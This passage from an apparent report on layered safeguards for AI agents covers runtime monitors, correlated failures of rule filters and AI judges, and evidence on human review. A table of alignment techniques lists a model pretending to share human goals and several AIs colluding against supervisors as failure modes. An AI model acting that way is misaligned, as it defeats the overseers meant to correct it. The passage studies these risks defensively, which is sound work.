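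In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path on the pavement. The robot's complex controller learned to drive by imitating examples, and its backup controllers followed a simple steering rule.

The monitor must trigger the backup before the robot is one metre off its path, because the robot needs room to stop. If the backup brakes by slowing the robot by two metres per second every second, the robot needs about 0.56 metres to stop from its top speed of 1.5 metres per second. When the robot is heading straight for the edge at that speed, the backup must take over no more than 0.44 metres from the path. At half that speed the robot needs only 0.14 metres, so the backup can take over as late as 0.86 metres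 from the path.

The monitor therefore has to know which states the backup can recover from without leaving the safe area. Engineers call this set of states the backup's safe region of attraction. If they overestimate it, the switch may come too late, and if they underestimate it, the backup takes over unnecessarily and the robot becomes slow or clumsy. Jäger and colleagues calculated the regions in advance for different curves in the path and gave the robot more than one backup, so the complex controller could keep control as long as at least one backup could recover.

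In each cycle, the complex controller proposes an action and the monitor predicts where it would take the robot. If a backup could recover from there, the action goes ahead. If not, the monitor rejects the action and the backup takes over immediately. The backup can handle the robot's current state because the monitor checked that state one cycle earlier, before allowing the action that led to it.

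The argument depends on how accurate the prediction is. Predicting one step ahead was enough in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof. Jäger and colleagues then used a more realistic simulation to find how far ahead the monitor had to predict, and checked the result on a real robot. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than 10% of each control cycle. Most of the effort comes earlier, when engineers have to analyse the backup for every condition in which they want the guarantee to hold.

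Handing control back needs care too, or the two controllers could keep switching back and forth. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) waits long enough for the backup to stabilise the robot. Jäger and colleagues instead check whether the robot is well inside a smaller region around the path, which avoids a fixed waiting time.

A monitor can also act as a shield, which blocks or changes a single action without switching away from the complex controller. The database agent's rule filter is a simple shield. Like the proofs in guaranteed safe AI, shields and switches depend on an accurate description of the world. If the description omits a pedestrian, as in an example from Zheng and colleagues, the monitor won't protect that person.

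### Why language tasks often lack a boundary

The robot's monitor tracks two main numbers, the robot's distance from the path and its direction. Both change gradually, in ways that can be predicted from physics. Language tasks rarely have numbers like these. A command that deletes the right accounts can differ by one word from a command that deletes the wrong ones, so the agent does not approach the error gradually in a way a monitor could measure.

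People may also disagree about where the boundary is. Even "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone specifies the circumstances, and Zheng and colleagues consider safety hard to specify at all for many open-ended tasks. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a model that rewrites a text, which may help a non-native speaker or a plagiarist. A guard with access only to the text cannot distinguish these uses.

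There also isn't always a safe state to switch to. A drone can hover, but a driverless car can't always stop safely where it is. If the agent has already emailed 3,000 of the 9,000 customers to say their accounts are closing, those customers will still believe the message after the agent stops. Refusing to act can also do harm, for instance if a customer needs to cancel a payment before midnight.

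The company can still set a boundary for part of the agent's work. It could let the agent change data only while the latest backup is less than 24 hours old and the changes since then are few enough for staff to restore within a day. If either condition failed, a short program would switch the agent to read-only access. Like the robot's monitor, this program would act while recovery is still possible. It would protect the company's records, but it wouldn't stop the agent from sending false emails.

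### How layers can interfere with each other

Every new layer can fail in new ways. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to a building with sprinklers, whose designers also have to consider what happens if the sprinklers break. Similarly, an automatic switch to read-only access could trigger by mistake during the busiest hour of the year.

Layers can also change how the rest of the system behaves. A self-driving car may have to avoid a safe manoeuvre because it would trigger the emergency brake. In the company, an employee who is tired of waiting for approval might split a deletion of 6,000 records into two of 3,000, and the filter would let both through without review.

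Rules can also contradict each other. Baracaldo imagines an agent that may not send emails but must alert an emergency contact if a user is in danger of self-harm. Someone has to decide in advance which rule takes priority. Hospitals have long had a similar problem with medical records, and some let an emergency doctor open a patient's chart without the usual permission. The company could create such an exception for urgent repairs to its database, but it would have to carefully restrict and log the exception's use, because anyone who can invoke it can bypass the other checks.

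## Tests of whether automatic checks fail together

Suppose a company puts ten checks around its database agent, and each check misses one dangerous command in ten. If the misses are independent, all ten checks will miss only one dangerous command in ten billion (0.1¹⁰). If the misses coincide perfectly, the ten checks will still miss one in ten, no better than a single check. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses these two extremes to explain why it matters so much whether safeguards fail together.

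Multiplying the checks' individual miss rates is appealing because testing the joint rate directly is impractical. By the rule of three, the company would need about 30 billion dangerous commands to show directly that the ten checks jointly miss at most one in ten billion. A few hundred are enough to show that each check misses about one in ten. But if the company tests the checks one at a time, it gets from one in ten to one in ten billion only by assuming that they fail independently.

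### How engineers count layers

The psychologist James Reason pictured safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are the conditions in which that safeguard fails, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. The Swiss cheese model is a good reminder that any safeguard can fail, but it provides no way to calculate how often they all fail together.

Chemical plants use a quantitative method called layers of protection analysis. Engineers estimate how often something goes wrong and set a target for how often it may end in an accident. The gap between the two is the risk reduction that the layers must provide, as Chambers explains in a paper on the method. Engineers express this reduction as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a layer doesn't work when needed.

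The company could do the same for its agent, which writes 20 dangerous commands a year. If it accepts lasting damage once in 50 years, its layers together may miss one dangerous command in 1,000. If a filter, an AI judge and a human reviewer each miss one in ten, the company still can't multiply the three rates to get one in 1,000, because the reviewer receives only flagged commands and can't stop one that the filter and the judge both miss. The filter and the judge alone would let through a dangerous command about once every five years.

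Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) also says that a plant operator who relies on the control system's own sensor is not an independent layer. It warned that the regulator would not accept credit for such an operator.

Separate equipment can also fail together. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, staff watched a gauge while a tank filled with petrol, and an independent switch was supposed to stop the filling if the level got too high. According to the Health and Safety Executive's account, reproduced in an Open University course, the gauge stuck while the switch was out of order. Petrol overflowed, a cloud of vapour exploded and the fire lasted five days. Faulty design and maintenance had affected both devices.

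Engineers account for common-cause failures like this with the beta factor, the share of one layer's failures whose cause also disables the others. Suppose two layers each fail once in 1,000 times. If they are independent, both fail together once in a million times. With a beta factor of 10%, both fail together at least once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often. The second layer then makes the system about ten times safer, rather than the thousand times the company had expected.

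### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence in software is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). It examined the practice of running separately written programs and using the majority output. Aircraft and railway systems already ran pairs of such programs and compared their outputs, but Knight and Leveson suspected that people who work separately still make the same mistakes.

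Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's.

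Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. If failures were independent, that would happen in fewer than one in 4,000 experiments of this size, even if every program failed on 1% of inputs, a higher rate than any of them had. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for software engineers, quotes the conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

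The result was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some supporters of the majority method of making inaccurate statements about their work. A fair criticism is that the experiment tested only one problem and the programmers were students, most of whom had only a few months of work experience.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 of the next million tests, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

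Using the majority output of three programs still reduced failures a lot. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three failed 131 times on average, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. But if the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once. So a company has good reason to use three programs, but multiplying their failure rates would greatly overstate their reliability.

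### Why hard cases defeat everyone

Programs can fail together even if their programmers never meet and no common fault disables them. Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 that this can happen because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

Suppose 90% of dangerous commands are easy to recognise and 10% are hard. Two checks each miss 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, which makes 10% overall. Whatever the command, one check's miss makes the other's neither more nor less likely. One might expect them to miss 1% of all commands together, but the correct calculation is

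0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%

Almost all of that comes from the hard commands. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the general result as

joint miss rate = average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the cases that are hard for A are also hard for B. In the example, it is 2.25 percentage points.

Littlewood and Miller added in 1989 that the covariance can also be negative. If engineers build two checks in different ways, different cases may be hard for each. Suppose a different 10% of commands are hard for the second check, and the first check's hard cases are easy for it. Each check still misses 10% overall, but together they miss only 0.75%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. This is a reason to look for checks that work differently, even if they are no more accurate.

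Ghanem expects AI models to have the opposite problem when they check each other's work. Models trained on much the same text may overlook the mistakes that other models tend to make, because those mistakes are common to all of them. Ordinary code analysers aren't trained on that text, and their main weakness is that they check only for the kinds of fault their programmers anticipated. If Ghanem is right, a rule filter and an AI judge should fail together less often than two AI judges.

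### Yang's test of rules and AI judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether automatic checks fail together on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. Each action had a label for whether a safe system should allow it, warn about it or block it, and the label was "block" for 560 of them. The checks were a rule layer of 174 text patterns and four AI judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The judges received each action without its human-written description, which often gave away the correct label.

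The rules alone missed 13.4% of the 560 dangerous actions, and Opus alone missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.4% of the time. They did so 1.3% of the time, on seven actions. Haiku alone also missed 10.5%. Haiku and Opus both missed 5.2% of the actions, or 29, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

If the company's checks behaved like this, Haiku and Opus would together miss about one of the agent's 20 dangerous commands a year. The rules and Opus would together miss about one every four years, even though the rules are less accurate than Haiku.

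### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, all equally accurate, that would miss as much as the real ones do together. If each of n independent layers misses a share g of the dangerous actions, together they miss gⁿ. Solving for n gives

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052, so n is −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.32. The company would be paying for two judges and getting the protection of about one and a third. For the rules and Opus, g is 0.119 and the joint miss rate is 0.0125, which gives 2.06.

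The lowest possible value is 1 only if the layers are equally accurate. Suppose one layer misses 50% and another 5%, and the weaker layer also misses everything the better one misses. The weaker layer then adds nothing, yet the formula gives 1.62. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value next to each result. For the pairs discussed so far it is at most 1.06, so their results are easy to interpret.

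Some judges also had a habit of asking for a human review instead of blocking an action. Yang counted the misses in two ways, with a request for review either as a catch or as a miss:

| Layers | Joint misses if review is a catch | Equivalent layers | Joint misses if review is a miss | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
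| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 1.94 | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.77 |

The values based on five or fewer joint misses are rough, but the row for the four judges shows how much the scoring matters. GPT-5.5 asked for review on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% if those requests count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. As a result, the four judges together did slightly better than the rules and Opus when requests counted as catches, and much worse when they didn't. The choice of scoring method reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The right method depends on how often human reviewers make the correct decision, and Yang didn't test any reviewers.

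Adding a judge from a different company hardly helped. Yang tested one from DeepSeek on two of the three sets of actions, and its pairs with the other judges were equivalent to between 1.26 and 1.43 independent layers. Yang estimates that hard cases explain between 32% and 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on how one measures difficulty, so the experiment can't establish how much comes from the way the models work.

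### What another layer adds

Yang found that a check's accuracy when used alone, which is what companies usually report, is a poor guide to its value as an extra layer. A package of additional rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting requests for review as misses. But the package did not help any group of three judges catch more dangerous actions, because the judges already caught everything the new rules did. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, yet it caught a few that groups of three judges had missed.

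Yang also compared adding the rule layer with adding a fourth judge, for each of the four possible groups of three judges. Across the four comparisons, the rules caught 86 actions that the three judges had missed, and the fourth judge caught 22. If requests for review count as catches, the totals fall to 31 and 21.

Extra layers also raise more false alarms, since any one of them can stop a safe action. When Yang repeated the test with an older version of Sonnet, the older model missed 21 dangerous actions instead of 95 but raised 76 false alarms instead of 4. The overlap between checks barely changed. With requests for review counted as misses, pairs of judges in the repeated test were worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules combined with one judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18.

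### How far Yang's result reaches

Yang found no clear link between the misses of rules and those of judges, but most pairs had too few joint misses to rule out a moderate link. A statistical test designed to establish that rules and judges are independent did not do so, and Yang reported this instead of choosing an easier test.

The good result for rules also depends on whether they cover the area of work. On 87 dangerous actions in areas the standard rules did not target, such as cloud services, the rule layer missed 53%. A layer that misses half of all dangerous actions lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two fail independently. On these 87 actions, the value for the rules and Sonnet was 1.75, barely above its minimum of 1.64.

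Every layer missed most cases in a set of risky commands from another research team. The overlap between the rules' misses and one judge's misses was only about halfway between independence and complete overlap, but the pairs of judges overlapped more.

The study is a preprint by one author, Yang, who also developed the rule system and, with his project, the three main sets of actions. He had added rules after finding cases in the largest set that the existing rules missed. People or language models wrote the actions in the main sets for testing, so these actions may not resemble the commands a company's agent writes in ordinary use. In half of the batches meant for one version of Opus, another version answered, and Yang noticed only because he had recorded which model answered each call.

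The experiment also didn't include anyone adapting an action to get past the checks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that safeguards can complement each other, but that determined attackers can defeat them even when they are combined.

These limits make the exact values uncertain. The broader finding that AI judges tend to miss the same cases is better supported, because other researchers have found shared errors in quite different tasks.

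### Errors that AI models share

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI judges label about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of these mistakes came from judges wrongly choosing the label "contradiction", so the judges shared a bias.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into an effective number of votes:

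9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

This number measures how much information a panel's votes contain, whereas Yang's equivalent layers measure how rarely every layer misses. A company could add many more similar judges and gain little, because with the same correlation even an unlimited number would provide no more information than about 2.6 independent votes (1 / 0.391).

Models from different companies share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Such close agreement may mean there is a link the companies haven't disclosed, and a customer could not discover it from the brand names.

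They also found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. Ghanem reports that Goel and colleagues found the same pattern, and also that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. If errors continue to become more correlated as accuracy improves, replacing two mediocre judges with two excellent ones would reduce total misses, but both judges would miss the same problem in a larger share of the remaining cases.

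Some of this overlap could come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and the researcher will record a shared error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it examined got wrong. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and 36 did so on six others. These could be very hard questions, popular misconceptions or mistakes in the key. The models are also now old. Still, faulty answer keys would not explain why the judges in Yang's study overlapped so much more with each other than with the rules, since all the layers were scored against the same labels.

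### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

The checks in these experiments work from outside the model. Dung and Mai ask whether techniques for making the model itself safe would also fail together. They didn't measure this. They took seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them, and judged from the research literature which techniques each condition threatens:

| Technique | How it aims to make AI safe | Conditions that threaten it |
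|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the answers they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI helps to rate the answers by written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change patterns inside the model that relate to traits such as honesty | 2 |
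| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the results | 2 |

Two of the conditions concern how developers build AI: they may be unwilling to pay for safety, or a model's abilities may grow a great deal or very suddenly. Two more involve deliberate resistance: a model pretends to share human goals, or several AIs work together against their supervisors. The other three are that training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general, that judging an answer is not much easier than producing it, and that good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

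The three cheapest techniques, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, share five of the seven weaknesses, so combining them may give much less protection than the number of techniques suggests. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. The only weakness they clearly share is that good behaviour may not carry over, which affects six of the seven techniques. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, but whether debate works in practice is still an open question.

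The analysis is useful for deciding what to test, but it can't provide a joint miss rate. Dung and Mai count a condition as a weakness if there is a "non-negligible chance" that the technique fails under it. Two techniques could share all seven weaknesses and still fail on different occasions, or share only one and often fail together because that condition occurs constantly. Dung and Mai describe their judgements as highly uncertain, and some conflict. They list iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their table, but warn in the text that it may be prone to both.

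## Trials of human oversight

Some of the AI judges in Yang's experiment asked for human review instead of blocking an action, which helps only if the reviewer decides correctly. To find out what a reviewer adds, researchers need to measure how well the AI and the person each perform alone and how well they perform together. A study that only compares people working with and without AI can show whether the AI helps them, but not whether their review improves on the AI alone.

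### What people and AI achieve together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that included all three measurements. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary), with a small correction for small samples.

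People with AI did better on average than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination of person and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Combining people with AI beat either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One team found both patterns with AI systems that were each 73% accurate. People identified 81% of birds correctly by themselves and 90% with the AI. They correctly judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake 55% of the time by themselves and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are bad at a task are also bad at knowing when to trust the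 AI.

Simple arithmetic shows why a reviewer can do harm. Suppose the AI is right in a share a of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of its mistakes but wrongly overrules a share s of its correct answers. Their joint accuracy is then

a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

If an AI is right 99% of the time and a reviewer corrects half of its mistakes, the reviewer improves overall accuracy only if they wrongly overrule fewer than about one in 200 correct answers. The more accurate the AI is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve its accuracy.

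However, accuracy counts all mistakes equally, which makes it a poor measure of safety. If the database agent's reviewer refuses a safe command, an employee has to ask again, but if the reviewer approves the wrong deletion, 9,000 customers lose their accounts. A reviewer could therefore lower average accuracy and still reduce risk. The meta-analysis is a good reason to test human review before relying on it, but it doesn't show that review is useless as a layer.

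The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost performance on decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). Approving or refusing a command is a decision task. Combinations seemed to gain on tasks in which people created something, such as writing (g = 0.19), but that gain could be due to chance. In these experiments, it made no significant difference whether the AI explained its advice or stated how confident it was.

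### Experiments with generative AI

Most of the AI systems in those experiments were not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, including language models, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), and the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35), so the earlier result wasn't just due to older kinds of AI. But only 171 of the comparisons included the AI alone, so most of these experiments can't show what the person contributed.

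Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations from the AI had made no clear difference in the earlier analysis, but in this one they were associated with larger gains over people alone. These are correlations across very different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat them as ideas to test. The averages also combine speed, accuracy and creative quality, so a company can't use them to estimate how often its reviewer would stop a dangerous command.

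The analysis is an example of people supervising AI agents. Agents searched for papers, decided which ones qualified and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. By the rule of three, even 30 checks that found no errors would show only that the error rate is probably below 10%. A second agent, built on a different family of models, checked more papers and largely agreed with the first. But Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors.

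### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error it can lead to. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a deletion because the AI judge gave it a low danger score. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't point it out.

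Reviewers may also lose vigilance when errors are rare. Suppose the company sets its AI judge to flag 3% of safe commands. The reviewer then receives about 6,000 safe commands and 19 dangerous ones a year. Someone who approves all of them without reading them will work quickly and be right 99.7% of the time. Careful reading makes a difference only about once every three weeks, so a reviewer might gradually stop doing it.

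The company may not notice the decline, because 19 real cases a year are too few to measure a miss rate. It could mix in test commands that look dangerous but that the database will never run. If the reviewer caught 300 out of 300, the company could be fairly confident that the miss rate on such commands was below 1%. Collecting 300 real cases would take almost 16 years. Test commands also make dangerous-looking cases more common, which should help the reviewer stay alert. They would have to look realistic, though, since people can learn to recognise a test just as models can.

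### A trial of AI in breast screening

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the scans that need only one reader. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

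In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, an AI system first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, so about 92% of the scans in this group had only one reader. As a fallback, two radiologists read the 342 scans that the software failed to analyse.

Doctors then recorded interval cancers, which are cancers that women learn about after a screening has found nothing and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the results:

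| | AI and one or two readers | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. The difference in interval cancers, about 82 with AI compared with 93 without, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). But the trial only had to show that AI didn't make screening much worse. The researchers had judged beforehand that an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than in the control group would be an acceptable risk. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI group passed.

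Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient. Here most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, and detections of the least aggressive kind of very early cancer did not increase. That is reassuring, although it doesn't directly show whether fewer women will die.

### Why the Swedish arrangement worked

Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had been reading screening scans for more than five years, and 11 read over 5,000 a year. The software hid its marks for possible tumours until the radiologists had finished reading an image and turned the marks on, so they formed their own opinion first.

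The radiologists could see the risk scores from the start, however. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". A radiologist who knows that cancer is rare among low-scoring scans and more common among high-scoring ones should raise fewer false alarms on the first group and look harder at the second. The trial was therefore designed to let the AI direct radiologists' attention without telling them what they would find.

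The radiologists also had the authority to disagree with the AI. Their instructions were to call women back for further tests if the AI put their scans in the top 1% for risk, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They called back only 39% of these women. Calling back everyone with a score of 10 would have meant about 3,800 recalls, compared with the actual 1,110 across the whole AI group.

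How AI fits into the work may matter as much as its accuracy. In two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, adding AI in other ways increased cancer detection by only 4–5%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from its procedure or its different software. The trial tested the whole arrangement at once, so it can't show which part made the difference.

The trial shows that AI can replace the second reader for most scans. It had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it doesn't show how many cancers the remaining reader adds. Gommers said in comments carried by AJMC, a medical news outlet, that the results don't support replacing radiologists. The trial used one AI system and one make of X-ray machine in one region of Sweden, so other screening programmes may get different results.

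### Whether doctors lose skill

A reviewer who can't do the task without AI can't take over when the AI fails. Research on colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, suggests this could become a problem. One measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations that find an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined past records from four Polish centres. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. With samples of this size, chance could account for a difference of about 4.5 percentage points, so the six-point fall is probably not due to chance alone.

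The study was observational, so a commentary quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025) went too far in calling the result the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. After AI was introduced, the date of an examination randomly determined whether doctors used it. But the fall is a difference between the periods before and after AI's introduction, which were not randomised, so other changes at the same time could explain it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the UK's Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 and that the heavier workload might have caused the decline (republished by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The detection rate would also have fallen, without any loss of skill, if patients in the later period were less likely to have adenomas.

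Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. They may have lost more skill than AI could make up for, but a busier clinic or healthier patients would also explain why the rates were lower both with and without AI.

A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did clearly better or worse after using AI than before.

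This study's before-and-after comparison was planned in advance and followed the same doctors, which makes it stronger than the Polish study on this question. Neither comparison was randomised, though, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors in this study did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The results also don't rule out a fall in the experienced doctors' rate from 28% to about 23%. Skill loss therefore remains possible but unproven. A hospital that wants its doctors to serve as a fallback could schedule some sessions without AI, which would give them practice and reveal any decline.

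### The legal duty and the false comfort

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

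These are sensible requirements, but a reviewer can meet all of them and still miss most of the system's errors. Being aware of automation bias, for example, won't help much if the reviewer has only a few seconds for each case.

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore create a "false sense of security" and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. In the magazine article *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, Green and Kak (2021) note the irony that organisations introduce algorithms to make up for human weaknesses and then rely on humans to correct the algorithms.

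Green wrote about the 2021 draft of the AI Act, but the final Article 14 takes much the same approach. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is also becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, both in a White House framework and in new state laws.

Green would require government agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification. The MASAI trial is a good example of such evidence, but it also suggests that Green's pessimism about reviewers is too broad, because trained people can oversee an AI system well when the work is designed around them and the result is measured.

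### What reviewers need

Reviewers need enough time. As the University of Michigan's Ford School (2025) records, Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. Suppose a large company's AI agents escalate 10,000 actions a day and each review takes one minute. That is 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours, which takes 21 reviewers on eight-hour shifts:

10,000 / (60 × 8) ≈ 20.8

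This assumes that reviewers never take a break and that cases arrive evenly. If each person can review for six hours of a shift, the company needs 28 people a day. To cover seven days a week with staff who work five, it has to employ about 39, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. If 2,000 of the cases arrive in the same hour, it needs 34 people in that hour, or some cases must wait. The same arithmetic applies to the staff who remotely assist self-driving cars.

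Reviewers also need information that lets them judge the action itself, such as the number of active accounts a command would delete. If they have only the agent's summary, they may check only whether it sounds right.

Reviewers need the authority to refuse an agent's commands, and a company can undermine that authority without taking it away. If managers praise reviewers for speed and question every refusal, reviewers will soon learn to approve. The company could instead count a refusal as normal work, even if the command turns out to be safe, and let the reviewer pause the agent while someone investigates.

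Finally, reviewers need to form an independent judgement. The company could hide the AI judge's score until the reviewer has compared the request with the command and recorded a decision. MASAI hid the marks on the images in a similar way, but it showed its risk scores from the start, so the company would have to test whether hiding the score helps. If the extra step lengthens each review from one minute to two, the company with 10,000 escalations a day needs 42 reviewers a day instead of 21. If it can't afford them, it should restrict what its agents may do so that fewer actions need review.

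## How older industries put numbers on acceptable risk

A company that has measured how often its layers fail together still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. The mining, power, aviation and chemical industries faced this decision long before AI, and their regulators often set a numerical limit. How they chose the limit matters, because a limit copied from another industry may depend on facts that are true only in that industry.

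### What "reasonably practicable" means

In 1949 the Court of Appeal in England decided a claim over the death of a miner named Edwards, who was killed when the side of an underground roadway fell on him. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to keep the roof and sides of such roads secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the duty was absolute, and an owner who breached it could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not "reasonably practicable".

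In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith explained what "reasonably practicable" means. The mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk alone only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. A precaution is therefore still compulsory when the sacrifice only slightly outweighs the risk.

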